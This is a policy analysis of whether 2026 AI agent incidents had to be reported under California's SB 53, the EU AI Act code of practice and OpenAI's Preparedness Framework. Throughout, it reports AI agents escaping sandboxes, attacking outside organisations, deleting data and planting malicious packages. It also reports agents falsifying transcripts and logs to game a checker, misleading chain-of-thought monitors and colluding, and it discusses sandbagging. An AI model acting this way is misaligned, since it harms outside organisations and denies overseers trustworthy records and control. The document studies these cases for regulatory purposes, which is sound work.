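In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed whether the incident met the clause's conditions. Writing in July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, they judged it "far less clear" that the incident met all of them than that it met some. The evidence from August strengthens some parts of the case for reporting more than others.

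**Deceptive techniques.** In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have used deception, because the agents had tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. They also saw an innocent explanation, that the agents had simply used every available means, and noted that public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. It is now clear that many had. The transcripts contain false entries, and agents wrote that they wanted to make cheating look legitimate. Anthropic's experience is a reason to be wary of a model's account of its own beliefs, but in this case the agents' actions match what they wrote.

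A developer could still reply that in these cases the agents may have developed a deceptive technique without using it, since a log entry reading "SPOOFTEST" would not deceive anyone. An agent went further on 26 June, when it presented a forged credential to OpenAI's package service, which accepted it and granted administrator rights. If tricking software in this way counts as using a deceptive technique, then most hacking does too, because much of it consists of getting a machine to accept something false. It would also mean that OpenAI had found a possible example by 6 July, when it reported the flaw to the service's maker, days before the attack on Hugging Face.

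**Against the developer.** The false descriptions aimed at Hugging Face don't count here, because Hugging Face did not develop the models. The falsified transcripts are a stranger case, because the agents meant to deceive a checker that OpenAI had never built. It still seems right to treat OpenAI as the target, just as an employer is the intended target when an employee forges receipts for an audit that never takes place.

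**To subvert controls or monitoring.** The clause requires the model to use deception in order to subvert controls or monitoring. The agents subverted OpenAI's controls by leaving the sandbox and taking over the service meant to limit their internet access, but they did this mainly by exploiting software flaws. Most of the documented deception concerned their scores. The forged credential and the faked health signals fit this requirement best, but they have received much less attention than the falsified transcripts.

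A scorer that reads transcripts for signs of cheating is arguably monitoring. If "to subvert" expresses purpose, the falsified transcripts qualify. If it requires success, OpenAI can answer that nothing false reached its graders or monitors. OpenAI could add that the cheating would have made its models look better at hacking than they were, which would tend to prompt stricter safeguards. That makes the cheating less worrying than sandbagging, which can lead a developer to relax safeguards.

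The California clause exempts deceptive behaviour only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Press accounts treated this exemption as decisive. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described the reporting duty as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". Both omit the requirement that the evaluation be designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so Arnold and Llerena thought that the exemption arguably did not apply.

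Their reading is better, and what came out in August supports it. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned them that getting the flag any other way would count as failure. A test that forbids cheating is not designed to elicit falsified evidence of honest work. "Designed" refers to what the developer intended, and neither OpenAI nor ExploitGym's creators intended the tasks to be impossible, even if impossible tasks do elicit cheating.

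Arnold and Llerena thought **materially increased catastrophic risk** was the hardest condition to meet. The attack showed that agents could carry out a complex intrusion on their own, but most improvements in capability raise the potential for harm. Arnold and Llerena also saw only a distant connection between the limited losses at Hugging Face and mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

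OpenAI's own report supplies the best argument against them. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and describes the abilities they showed as "a critical shift in the security landscape". If agents can do this to a technology company while trying to pass a test, they could plausibly do a billion dollars of damage at a bank or a power company. However, OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall to less than 1 per cent of the original rate when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its coding product. This is reassuring about customers' use of the models, but much less so about research inside the company, where the agents had run without those protections.

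The clause also requires the model to deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates" the added risk, and the most alarming part of this incident was the hacking, not the deception. However, about a hundred agents adopted a method of falsifying the log, and a developer that can't rely on its logs is less likely to notice the next attack or to understand it afterwards. The case that the incident met this condition looked weak in July. It is now arguable, though not clear, that it did.

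The evidence available by the end of August could reasonably support a finding that the agents used deception against OpenAI to subvert its monitoring, and that the exemption did not apply. Even so, OpenAI may have had no duty to report, because the legislature added a condition on catastrophic risk in September 2025. The case for a mandatory report would have been strong under the July 2025 version of the bill.

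### The state's answer

Two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. It had been scheduled before the news broke, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold". According to Mission Local, he did not specify which condition the incident failed to meet. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The spokesperson's statement is true, but it doesn't address whether this incident involved a model deceiving its developer.

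The office, the press, and Arnold and Llerena reached similar conclusions, but their reasons have different implications for the next case. If the press accounts are right, almost anything a model does during a test is exempt. Developers test their most capable models heavily before release, often with safeguards switched off, so the state would receive the fewest reports about the models that most need watching. If Arnold and Llerena are right, a test of hacking or coding does not generally exempt what a model does, and the question is how severe the incident was. Snow's word "threshold" also suggests a judgment about severity, but one word gives developers little guidance. Because developers decide for themselves whether the law requires a report, an official explanation would have been valuable.

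Snow's answer was defensible given what the public knew that day. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the attack, the 15-day deadline fell on 4 August. The state announced its view six days later. Wijk and colleagues did not learn until their third visit, on 15 and 16 August, that agents had successfully falsified records, which bears directly on the word "deceptive". They published this on 26 August. SB 53 lets a developer amend a report when it learns more, but only if it has already filed one.

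Arnold and Llerena had predicted this problem. They see incident reports as a way to find out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, so they think it makes little sense to require that information before a report is due. In this case, three investigators needed six days on site and hundreds of thousands of dollars of computing to show that the agents had falsified their records, and they could do it only because OpenAI had let them in. That much work is reasonable for an investigation but far too much for deciding whether to send the state a short notice.

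Outsiders also can't check much, because the reports are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the hack.

### Anthropic's incidents and the case of recklessness

Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, also told legislators at the hearing about three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems "believing that they were still inside this evaluation exercise". Anthropic withdrew this explanation the following month. The legislators who might revise the clause had therefore heard an account of the OpenAI incident that did not mention the falsified records, and an account of the Claude incidents that turned out to be too generous.

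Anthropic's September assessment covers those three cases and a fourth that the company found in August. All four happened in exercises from the same outside supplier, where a configuration mistake had left internet access available although the instructions said there was none. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It needed an account to do this, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. When that failed, it turned to a free disposable email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

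In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. An internal research model attacked outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model usually carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning. It found no coordination between agents, no aims beyond the assigned task, and no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. METR has agreed to investigate independently, so these findings may change.

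If these findings hold, none of these incidents comes close to meeting California's clause. The models didn't deceive Anthropic, and they didn't need to subvert a control to reach the internet, because the configuration mistake had already removed it. But Claude Mythos 5 did plant harmful code in public and use what came back to enter the database of someone outside the company, which is comparable in one respect to what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

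One argument for extending a clause about deception to such conduct is that recklessness and deception can be very hard to tell apart. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, and tools for examining its internal activity gave weak evidence that some of its statements did not match its internal state. If the model did not believe what it wrote, its reasoning was deceptive, but the monitors would have been misled even if it had convinced itself.

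The argument against reading "deceptive techniques" broadly is that deception deserves its own category. A developer can use a reckless model's records to work out what happened, but deception makes the records unreliable, including the test results and logs on which every other judgement about the model's safety depends. A state that received reports of both under one heading would have trouble picking out the cases of deception. Developers could also reasonably object if the term covered any bad reasoning that happened to mislead a monitor.

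It would be better to leave the word alone and cover reckless conduct separately, through a duty to report when a developer's model enters someone else's systems without permission. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that deception should be enough to trigger a report but not necessary. The Office of Emergency Services is reasonably concerned about receiving reports of every minor security problem at an AI company, but a model breaking into an outside organisation is a much narrower class of event. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity. It had identified the first three in an earlier search and disclosed them in July, weeks before it corrected its account of the models' reasoning. Whether Claude Mythos 5 believed its own account would still matter a great deal for fixing the model, but the developer could tell the state that fifteen systems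 had installed a malicious package without settling that question first.

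## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Union's AI Office, although California officials had concluded that state law did not require a report. California's most relevant reporting category applies only if a model deceives its developer, while the closest EU category covers serious cybersecurity breaches, whatever the model was trying to do. In the EU, deception matters mainly in the risk assessments that developers carry out before and after releasing a model.

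### Article 55 and who has signed the code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Providers must assess and reduce the risks of these models. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

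The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's relevant chapter covers safety and security and is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it covers.

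The code is voluntary. A company that has not signed it must still comply with Article 55, but can do so in another way and is not committed to the code's deadlines. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that even following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, also included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

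### How scheming enters a risk assessment

Signatories must assess four risks for every model the chapter covers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The chapter lists deception, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification among the possible causes of loss of control. Even if a model seems well behaved, its developer has to write scenarios in which control could be lost, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

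An appendix lists features of a model that could create such risks, and it separates capabilities from propensities much as Balesni and colleagues do. The capabilities include deceiving people, evading human oversight, planning over long periods, and recognising when it is being evaluated. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive, power-seeking, and "colluding" with other AI models. Another is "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have.

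These last two propensities fit the events of 2026 well. OpenAI's agents colluded on a large scale, and Claude models attacked real companies without checking whether they were allowed to, which is close to lawlessness. California's deception clause covers neither propensity unless the model also deceives its developer.

The chapter also defines deception, which California's legislature did not. The term covers "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", including a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms. Under this definition, nobody has to prove that the model intended to mislead, and sandbagging counts. The Californian clause leaves both points open. The definition also covers models that deceive customers or the public instead of their developer.

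The definition has gaps, since a single lie might not be systematic and a failed lie produces no false belief. When OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts for a checker that did not exist, they may not have deceived anyone under this definition, although its further wording about evading oversight arguably covers what they did. These gaps matter less in a risk assessment than they would in a reporting rule, because the developer is trying to understand a tendency and can consider failed attempts.

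Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk of "model deception during model evaluations", because a model may hide what it can do. Examples include giving the model more computing power and better tools, improving the prompts, and fine-tuning (training the model further on a narrower task). Fine-tuning is probably the most useful of these against sandbagging, because it can bring out an ability the model had been withholding. The chapter also suggests reading the model's reasoning traces and measuring how well it can evade oversight. But a developer can meet this standard by using the best techniques available, even if they do not work very well.

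The developer must also give outside evaluators adequate access, which may include the model's chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, compared with the six days Wijk and colleagues spent at OpenAI on a different kind of investigation.

However, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Sandbagging could help a model meet the first condition, and the second covers only changes in behaviour that the developer knows about. The chapter requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but a model that hid its abilities well could still avoid the outside testing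 most likely to reveal them.

### The developer sets the line

After assessing the risk, a signatory must decide whether it is acceptable, using criteria that the signatory writes itself. For loss of control, these criteria must include measurable risk tiers, with at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory must define the tiers by capabilities and may also use propensities.

The code therefore favors capability thresholds, as Karnofsky's account does. Suppose a developer's highest tier covers models that could disable the company's monitoring without anyone noticing. A model that can do this reaches the tier even if it has never tried, while a weaker model that keeps trying and failing stays in a lower tier unless the developer has chosen to count propensities. The developer should still consider those attempts when it estimates the overall risk, and must leave a margin for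 safeguards that a model might circumvent or subvert. Even so, it has a lot of freedom in deciding how much the attempts matter.

The consequences are stronger than any in California's law. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before going further. "Use" includes the developer's own use, so the rule should also stop a company from relying internally on a model it considers too dangerous to sell.

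This is an action threshold, but the developer largely decides where to set it. The AI Office can review that decision because signatories must send it an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming the framework. By the time they release a model, they must also send a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable, though the office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days.

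The Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which this explanation would no longer hold. A developer could use this requirement to make an if-then commitment about scheming. For example, it could write that its safety case depends on the model not falsifying logs during ordinary work, and would fail if monitoring found that the model had falsified them. The chapter doesn't require developers to mention scheming here, but a regulator could reasonably ask why a report on loss of control had left it out.

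Evidence of scheming that appears after release can also make a Model Report out of date. A signatory must update the report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its argument for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Examples include a material change in the model's propensities, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. The signatory must then repeat the full risk assessment and, if the risk is no longer acceptable, restrict the model or improve its safeguards.

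This may be the code's most useful provision for catching scheming early. Reasonable grounds are much easier to establish than California's condition that the deception "demonstrates" a materially higher catastrophic risk. Near misses also count, so the provision can apply before anyone is hurt. Its weakness is that a regulator might learn about a deceptive model months after the developer did. The developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update and then another five business days to send it to the AI Office. For its most capable models, it must normally provide an updated report every six months anyway.

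### From harm to cybersecurity breaches

The rules on incidents are faster but cover less. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

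This definition fits Article 55 awkwardly because it refers to AI systems, meaning products such as a chatbot or a medical device, while Article 55 regulates the models inside them. The definition is easy to apply when a product causes harm, but harder to apply when a model behaves deceptively in a laboratory, where there may be no product and no victim.

The code partly fills the gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks and self-exfiltration, in which a model gets access to its own weights in secure storage or transfers them out. The deadlines depend on what the model's involvement led to:

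| Result | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer doesn't need proof that the model caused the result, because suspecting a link "with reasonable likelihood" is enough. The first report can therefore be limited to the basic facts and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule suits a case like Hugging Face, where investigators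 found the falsified transcripts weeks after the attack.

The addition of cybersecurity breaches has an uncertain legal basis, though. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. A developer could argue that a breach counts only if it leads to one of the harms listed in the Act, such as serious damage to property. That reading would be odd, since the code sets a separate five-day deadline for breaches, and signatories would have trouble defending it in good faith. A company that has not signed could make the argument more easily.

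The Commission's main guidance on serious incidents does not settle this. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the draft opened for consultation in September 2025 concerns Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. The draft (European Commission, 2025) mentions the separate duty under Article 55 but does not cover it. In November the Commission published a reporting template for that duty, which follows the code's list of required information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). The template helps a company that has decided to report, but is less useful for deciding whether it must.

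### Deception without harm or a breach

Suppose a developer discovers that its coding agent has spent two months altering its own activity logs to hide forbidden shortcuts from an automated monitor. The agent has stolen nothing and hurt nobody. This is scheming in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' sense, and probably deception as the code defines it, but it fits none of the four rows in the table. With a stretch, a lawyer might call the altered logs a cybersecurity breach, since the agent tampered with a security record, but it would be difficult to call the breach serious.

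The Next Web also noted that no reporting deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no concrete harm. The code defines "deception," but the definition affects only risk assessment, and the word does not appear in the commitment on reporting incidents.

A near miss can require a developer to update its Model Report or review its safety framework, but not to file an incident report. Developers must include data on related near misses when they report a serious incident, so the AI Office may learn of a near miss only after such an incident has occurred.

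In the example of the altered logs, the developer would therefore have to reconsider its risk assessment and eventually tell the AI Office through an updated Model Report. If the same agent had copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer would have five days to report it. The shorter deadline makes sense because copied weights may be impossible to recover. But a developer whose logs have been altered can't trust them, including any that would show whether the model had copied its weights, so a short early notice would be useful in that case too.

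### What OpenAI reported and what it did not

The Hugging Face break-in fits the category of serious cybersecurity breaches well. If OpenAI became aware of its agents' involvement on 20 July, when the two companies matched the stolen credentials, its five-day deadline was 25 July. OpenAI did not have to establish whether the agents had deceived anyone or posed a catastrophic risk, the questions that made the Californian clause hard to apply.

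OpenAI did not file a formal report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a public registry from which programmers install software written in the Ruby language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv, which published *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* on 18 September 2026. The spokesperson added that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Independent security researchers had made the incident public a week earlier. They said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

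OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but gave a milder account. It said they had used it to reach the internet for "harmless tasks" and to gather public information, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). It also said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit security flaws. Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, had stopped new sign-ups for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files.

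Whether OpenAI had to report this depends on which account is right. If the agents exploited a flaw or planted malicious files, the incident was a cyberattack on a service that many programmers depend on, and the five-day category probably applied. If they only used the registry as a route to public information, they broke out of their intended limits without clearly breaching anyone's security. The suspension and clean-up might still count as serious harm to property, but that would be a very broad reading of the phrase.

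A reasonable suspicion about the model's role is enough, so once OpenAI had good evidence of a breach, it could not wait for certainty before reporting it. The Brussels Times reported the company's confirmation on 12 September, so at least five days had passed when the Commission's spokesperson said there was no formal report. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incidents" fairly narrowly, since Hugging Face was the most serious of its known cases.

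A third incident makes OpenAI's interpretation harder to work out. Its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this, but The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, had confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report about it but had declined to say when. It is also unclear which duty the report came under.

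If The Next Web is right, OpenAI reported an incident in which nobody had shown measurable harm, but did not formally report one that had led a software registry to close registrations for four days. It would be hard to explain both decisions by a consistent, narrow reading of the law. A company might report the less serious case as a precaution, or because the press had already covered it, so its choices are a poor guide to what the law requires.

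Outside researchers revealed both the RubyGems and wiki incidents. The code asks signatories to look for incidents in media reports, social media and research papers as well as in their own logs, which seems wise after the events of 2026. But the deadline runs only from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company with weak monitoring gets more time.

### Does the Act cover unreleased models?

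Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. Anselm Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the incident therefore probably fell outside the reporting rules. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models that have been placed on the market, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market or enters service. On this literal reading, OpenAI had no clear duty to report because it was testing an unreleased model internally.

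The literal reading has the advantage of following the words of the Act. It also meets researchers' reasonable need to build and test risky models without treating each bad result as a matter for the regulator. Because the AI Office can impose large fines, it is more important that companies can tell from the law itself what they must do.

The opposing reading, that the rules also apply before release, is based on their purpose. The code commits signatories to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its recitals make clear that this includes development before release. It requires companies to find a model's risks acceptable before continuing to develop or use it. It also calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading the text in light of its aim to assess and reduce systemic risk. If a model attacks another company, the risk is much the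 same whether or not the model is on sale. Developers also tend to run their most capable models internally first, often with fewer safeguards, so a rule that began at release would miss the period when scheming might do the most damage.

The Act also gives this view some support. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test arguably becomes real-world testing when the model breaks into someone else's servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as something a company sets out to do, and OpenAI intended its test to stay in a sandbox. The argument would be stronger for a developer that knowingly let an unreleased agent operate on the open internet.

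The literal reading better describes what the Act requires for a model that has never reached the market, because a voluntary code can't remove an exclusion that legislators wrote into the law. But signatories have committed to report across the whole lifecycle, which would mean little if reporting began only at release, so the purposive reading better describes what they have promised. A signatory that didn't report an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be breaking its commitment, but might still have a good defence against a fine.

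Many real incidents will involve both released and unreleased models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. A provider whose released model takes part in an attack can hardly avoid the duty to report because most of the other agents ran on unreleased models. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the duty applied only when a released model took part, whether an incident had to be reported would depend largely on chance.

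The code offers one indirect way around the problem. A near miss or serious incident involving a "similar model" can require a developer to update the report on a model it has already released. If an unreleased research model is found to deceive its monitors, the developer should also reassess any product on the market with materially similar capabilities and propensities. The AI Office could then learn about the research model, though more slowly and perhaps in less detail.

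Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents during testing, whether through the code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft. The comparison suits attacks that reach outsiders, but it is less convincing for deception that a developer discovers and contains in its own laboratory, which is closer to a fault found on the ground. Guidance would help with both, but if Article 2(8) excludes these cases, only legislators can legally require developers to report them.

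### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after all three of OpenAI's incidents had begun. The office can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and require corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size.

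The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems but left these powers unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a further regulation, which took effect on 10 August and covers how the Commission gets access to models, appoints independent experts and conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine. These powers could matter a great deal in a case of suspected scheming, because the office would not have to rely on the developer's summary of what its model did, whereas Californian officials mostly do.

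Staffing may limit how often the office can use them. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the enforcing unit at 36 people. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter had recommended 100 for the office's AI safety unit. They had also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel, which the office has since launched (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Insiders may be the quickest source of information when a developer has found deception but decided that it doesn't have to report the finding.

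As a first step, the Commission had sent requests for information to selected developers by early September, without naming them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies voluntarily provided were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the Euronews article.

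On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific panel, a group of 60 outside experts, to discuss loss-of-control incidents and how far people can monitor models. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Herbosch among the members, along with Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three investigators who examined the Hugging Face transcripts.

These steps suggest that the Commission considers incidents during testing to be within its reach. But a request for information does not establish that a company broke the law, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers still dispute whether the research exclusion covers these cases. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use. She did not mention incident reporting,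 so the AI Office may learn a lot about how the companies contain their models, but the answers may not settle when a company must report a model that escapes.

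## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

California's SB 53 can hold a large developer to its own published safety framework. The first public dispute over that rule came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. The dispute was over whether a condition in one column of a table in the framework also limited the duty in the next column.

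### How the framework sorts risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy the company first published in December 2023. It covers "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. This threshold is far higher than the one SB 53 sets for catastrophic risk.

OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurability requirement is a problem for tracking scheming, because a risk that nobody can test for stays off the list however serious it might be.

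Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model rated High significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model rated Critical creates a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

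The ratings start with automated tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which recommends what to do. The company's leadership appoints the panel, makes the final decision and can act without the panel. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

### Where the framework deals with misalignment

Most of the safeguards for models rated High are meant to stop people from misusing them. Only the cybersecurity category also requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", because a model skilled at hacking might get past the sandboxes and monitors that the company relies on to control every other risk.

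An appendix lists five arguments OpenAI can use to meet this duty. The company can show that the model cannot act autonomously, that it has good values and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming, that it reliably follows instructions, that oversight would catch and stop it, or that its environment prevents it from doing damage. One argument is enough if it covers every plausible route to harm. Evidence of scheming would undermine the argument from good values, but OpenAI could still rely on the others.

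Scheming appears more directly in the framework's "research categories", which cover risks that do not meet the criteria for tracking. Three of them matter here:

| Research category | What it covers | "Potential response" |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
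| Sandbagging | Behaving so differently in tests that the results mislead | Use tests that overcome it, or a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability |
| Undermining safeguards | Deception, collusion with monitoring models, sabotage of safeguards | Require safeguards that withstand the behaviour if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |

These responses are only potential. In the research categories, OpenAI commits only to developing its account of the threat, working on better tests, sharing summaries where feasible and periodically reviewing the findings. The definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards include propensity as well as ability, so the framework addresses what a model tends to do, but mostly in the part that does not firmly require OpenAI to act.

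The previous version of the framework treated autonomy as a tracked risk. OpenAI demoted it in version 2.0, saying that its account of the threat was not yet mature enough. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected to the demotion, arguing that autonomy was emerging rapidly. Ten months later, OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on whether the model had this capability.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.3-Codex

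OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, describes the first model that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. The model had passed the company's thresholds on all three sets of hacking tests. In the simulated network tests, it passed 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor.

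In a note on misalignment safeguards, also in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous. The wording could suggest that High cybersecurity capability alone made these safeguards necessary, but OpenAI had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy. It acknowledged, however, that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks.

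OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but the monitors reviewed activity only afterwards and could not prevent harm. By OpenAI's own account, this monitoring would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, in which the company has to show that its protections are sufficient. If the duty applied, OpenAI needed a different argument or had to limit its internal use of the model.

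The Midas Project argued that the duty did apply (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It added that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said its proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgement.

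### The two readings of the table

The row for High cybersecurity capability has separate columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards. The threshold describes hacking ability and does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" is in the risk column, which explains how a model that could bypass sandboxing or monitoring might compromise OpenAI's control of all other risks. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, with no condition about autonomy.

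The Midas Project interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model that meets the threshold, with the risk column only explaining why. OpenAI thinks the risk column also limits when the safeguards are required.

OpenAI's reading has more support than its critics allowed. The safeguards column is headed "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and under the framework, staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first identifying the ways severe harm could plausibly happen in a given deployment. If the harm requires a model that can act alone for a long time, it makes little sense to demand safeguards for a model that can't. In the document it published with the model, OpenAI also disclosed the ambiguity.

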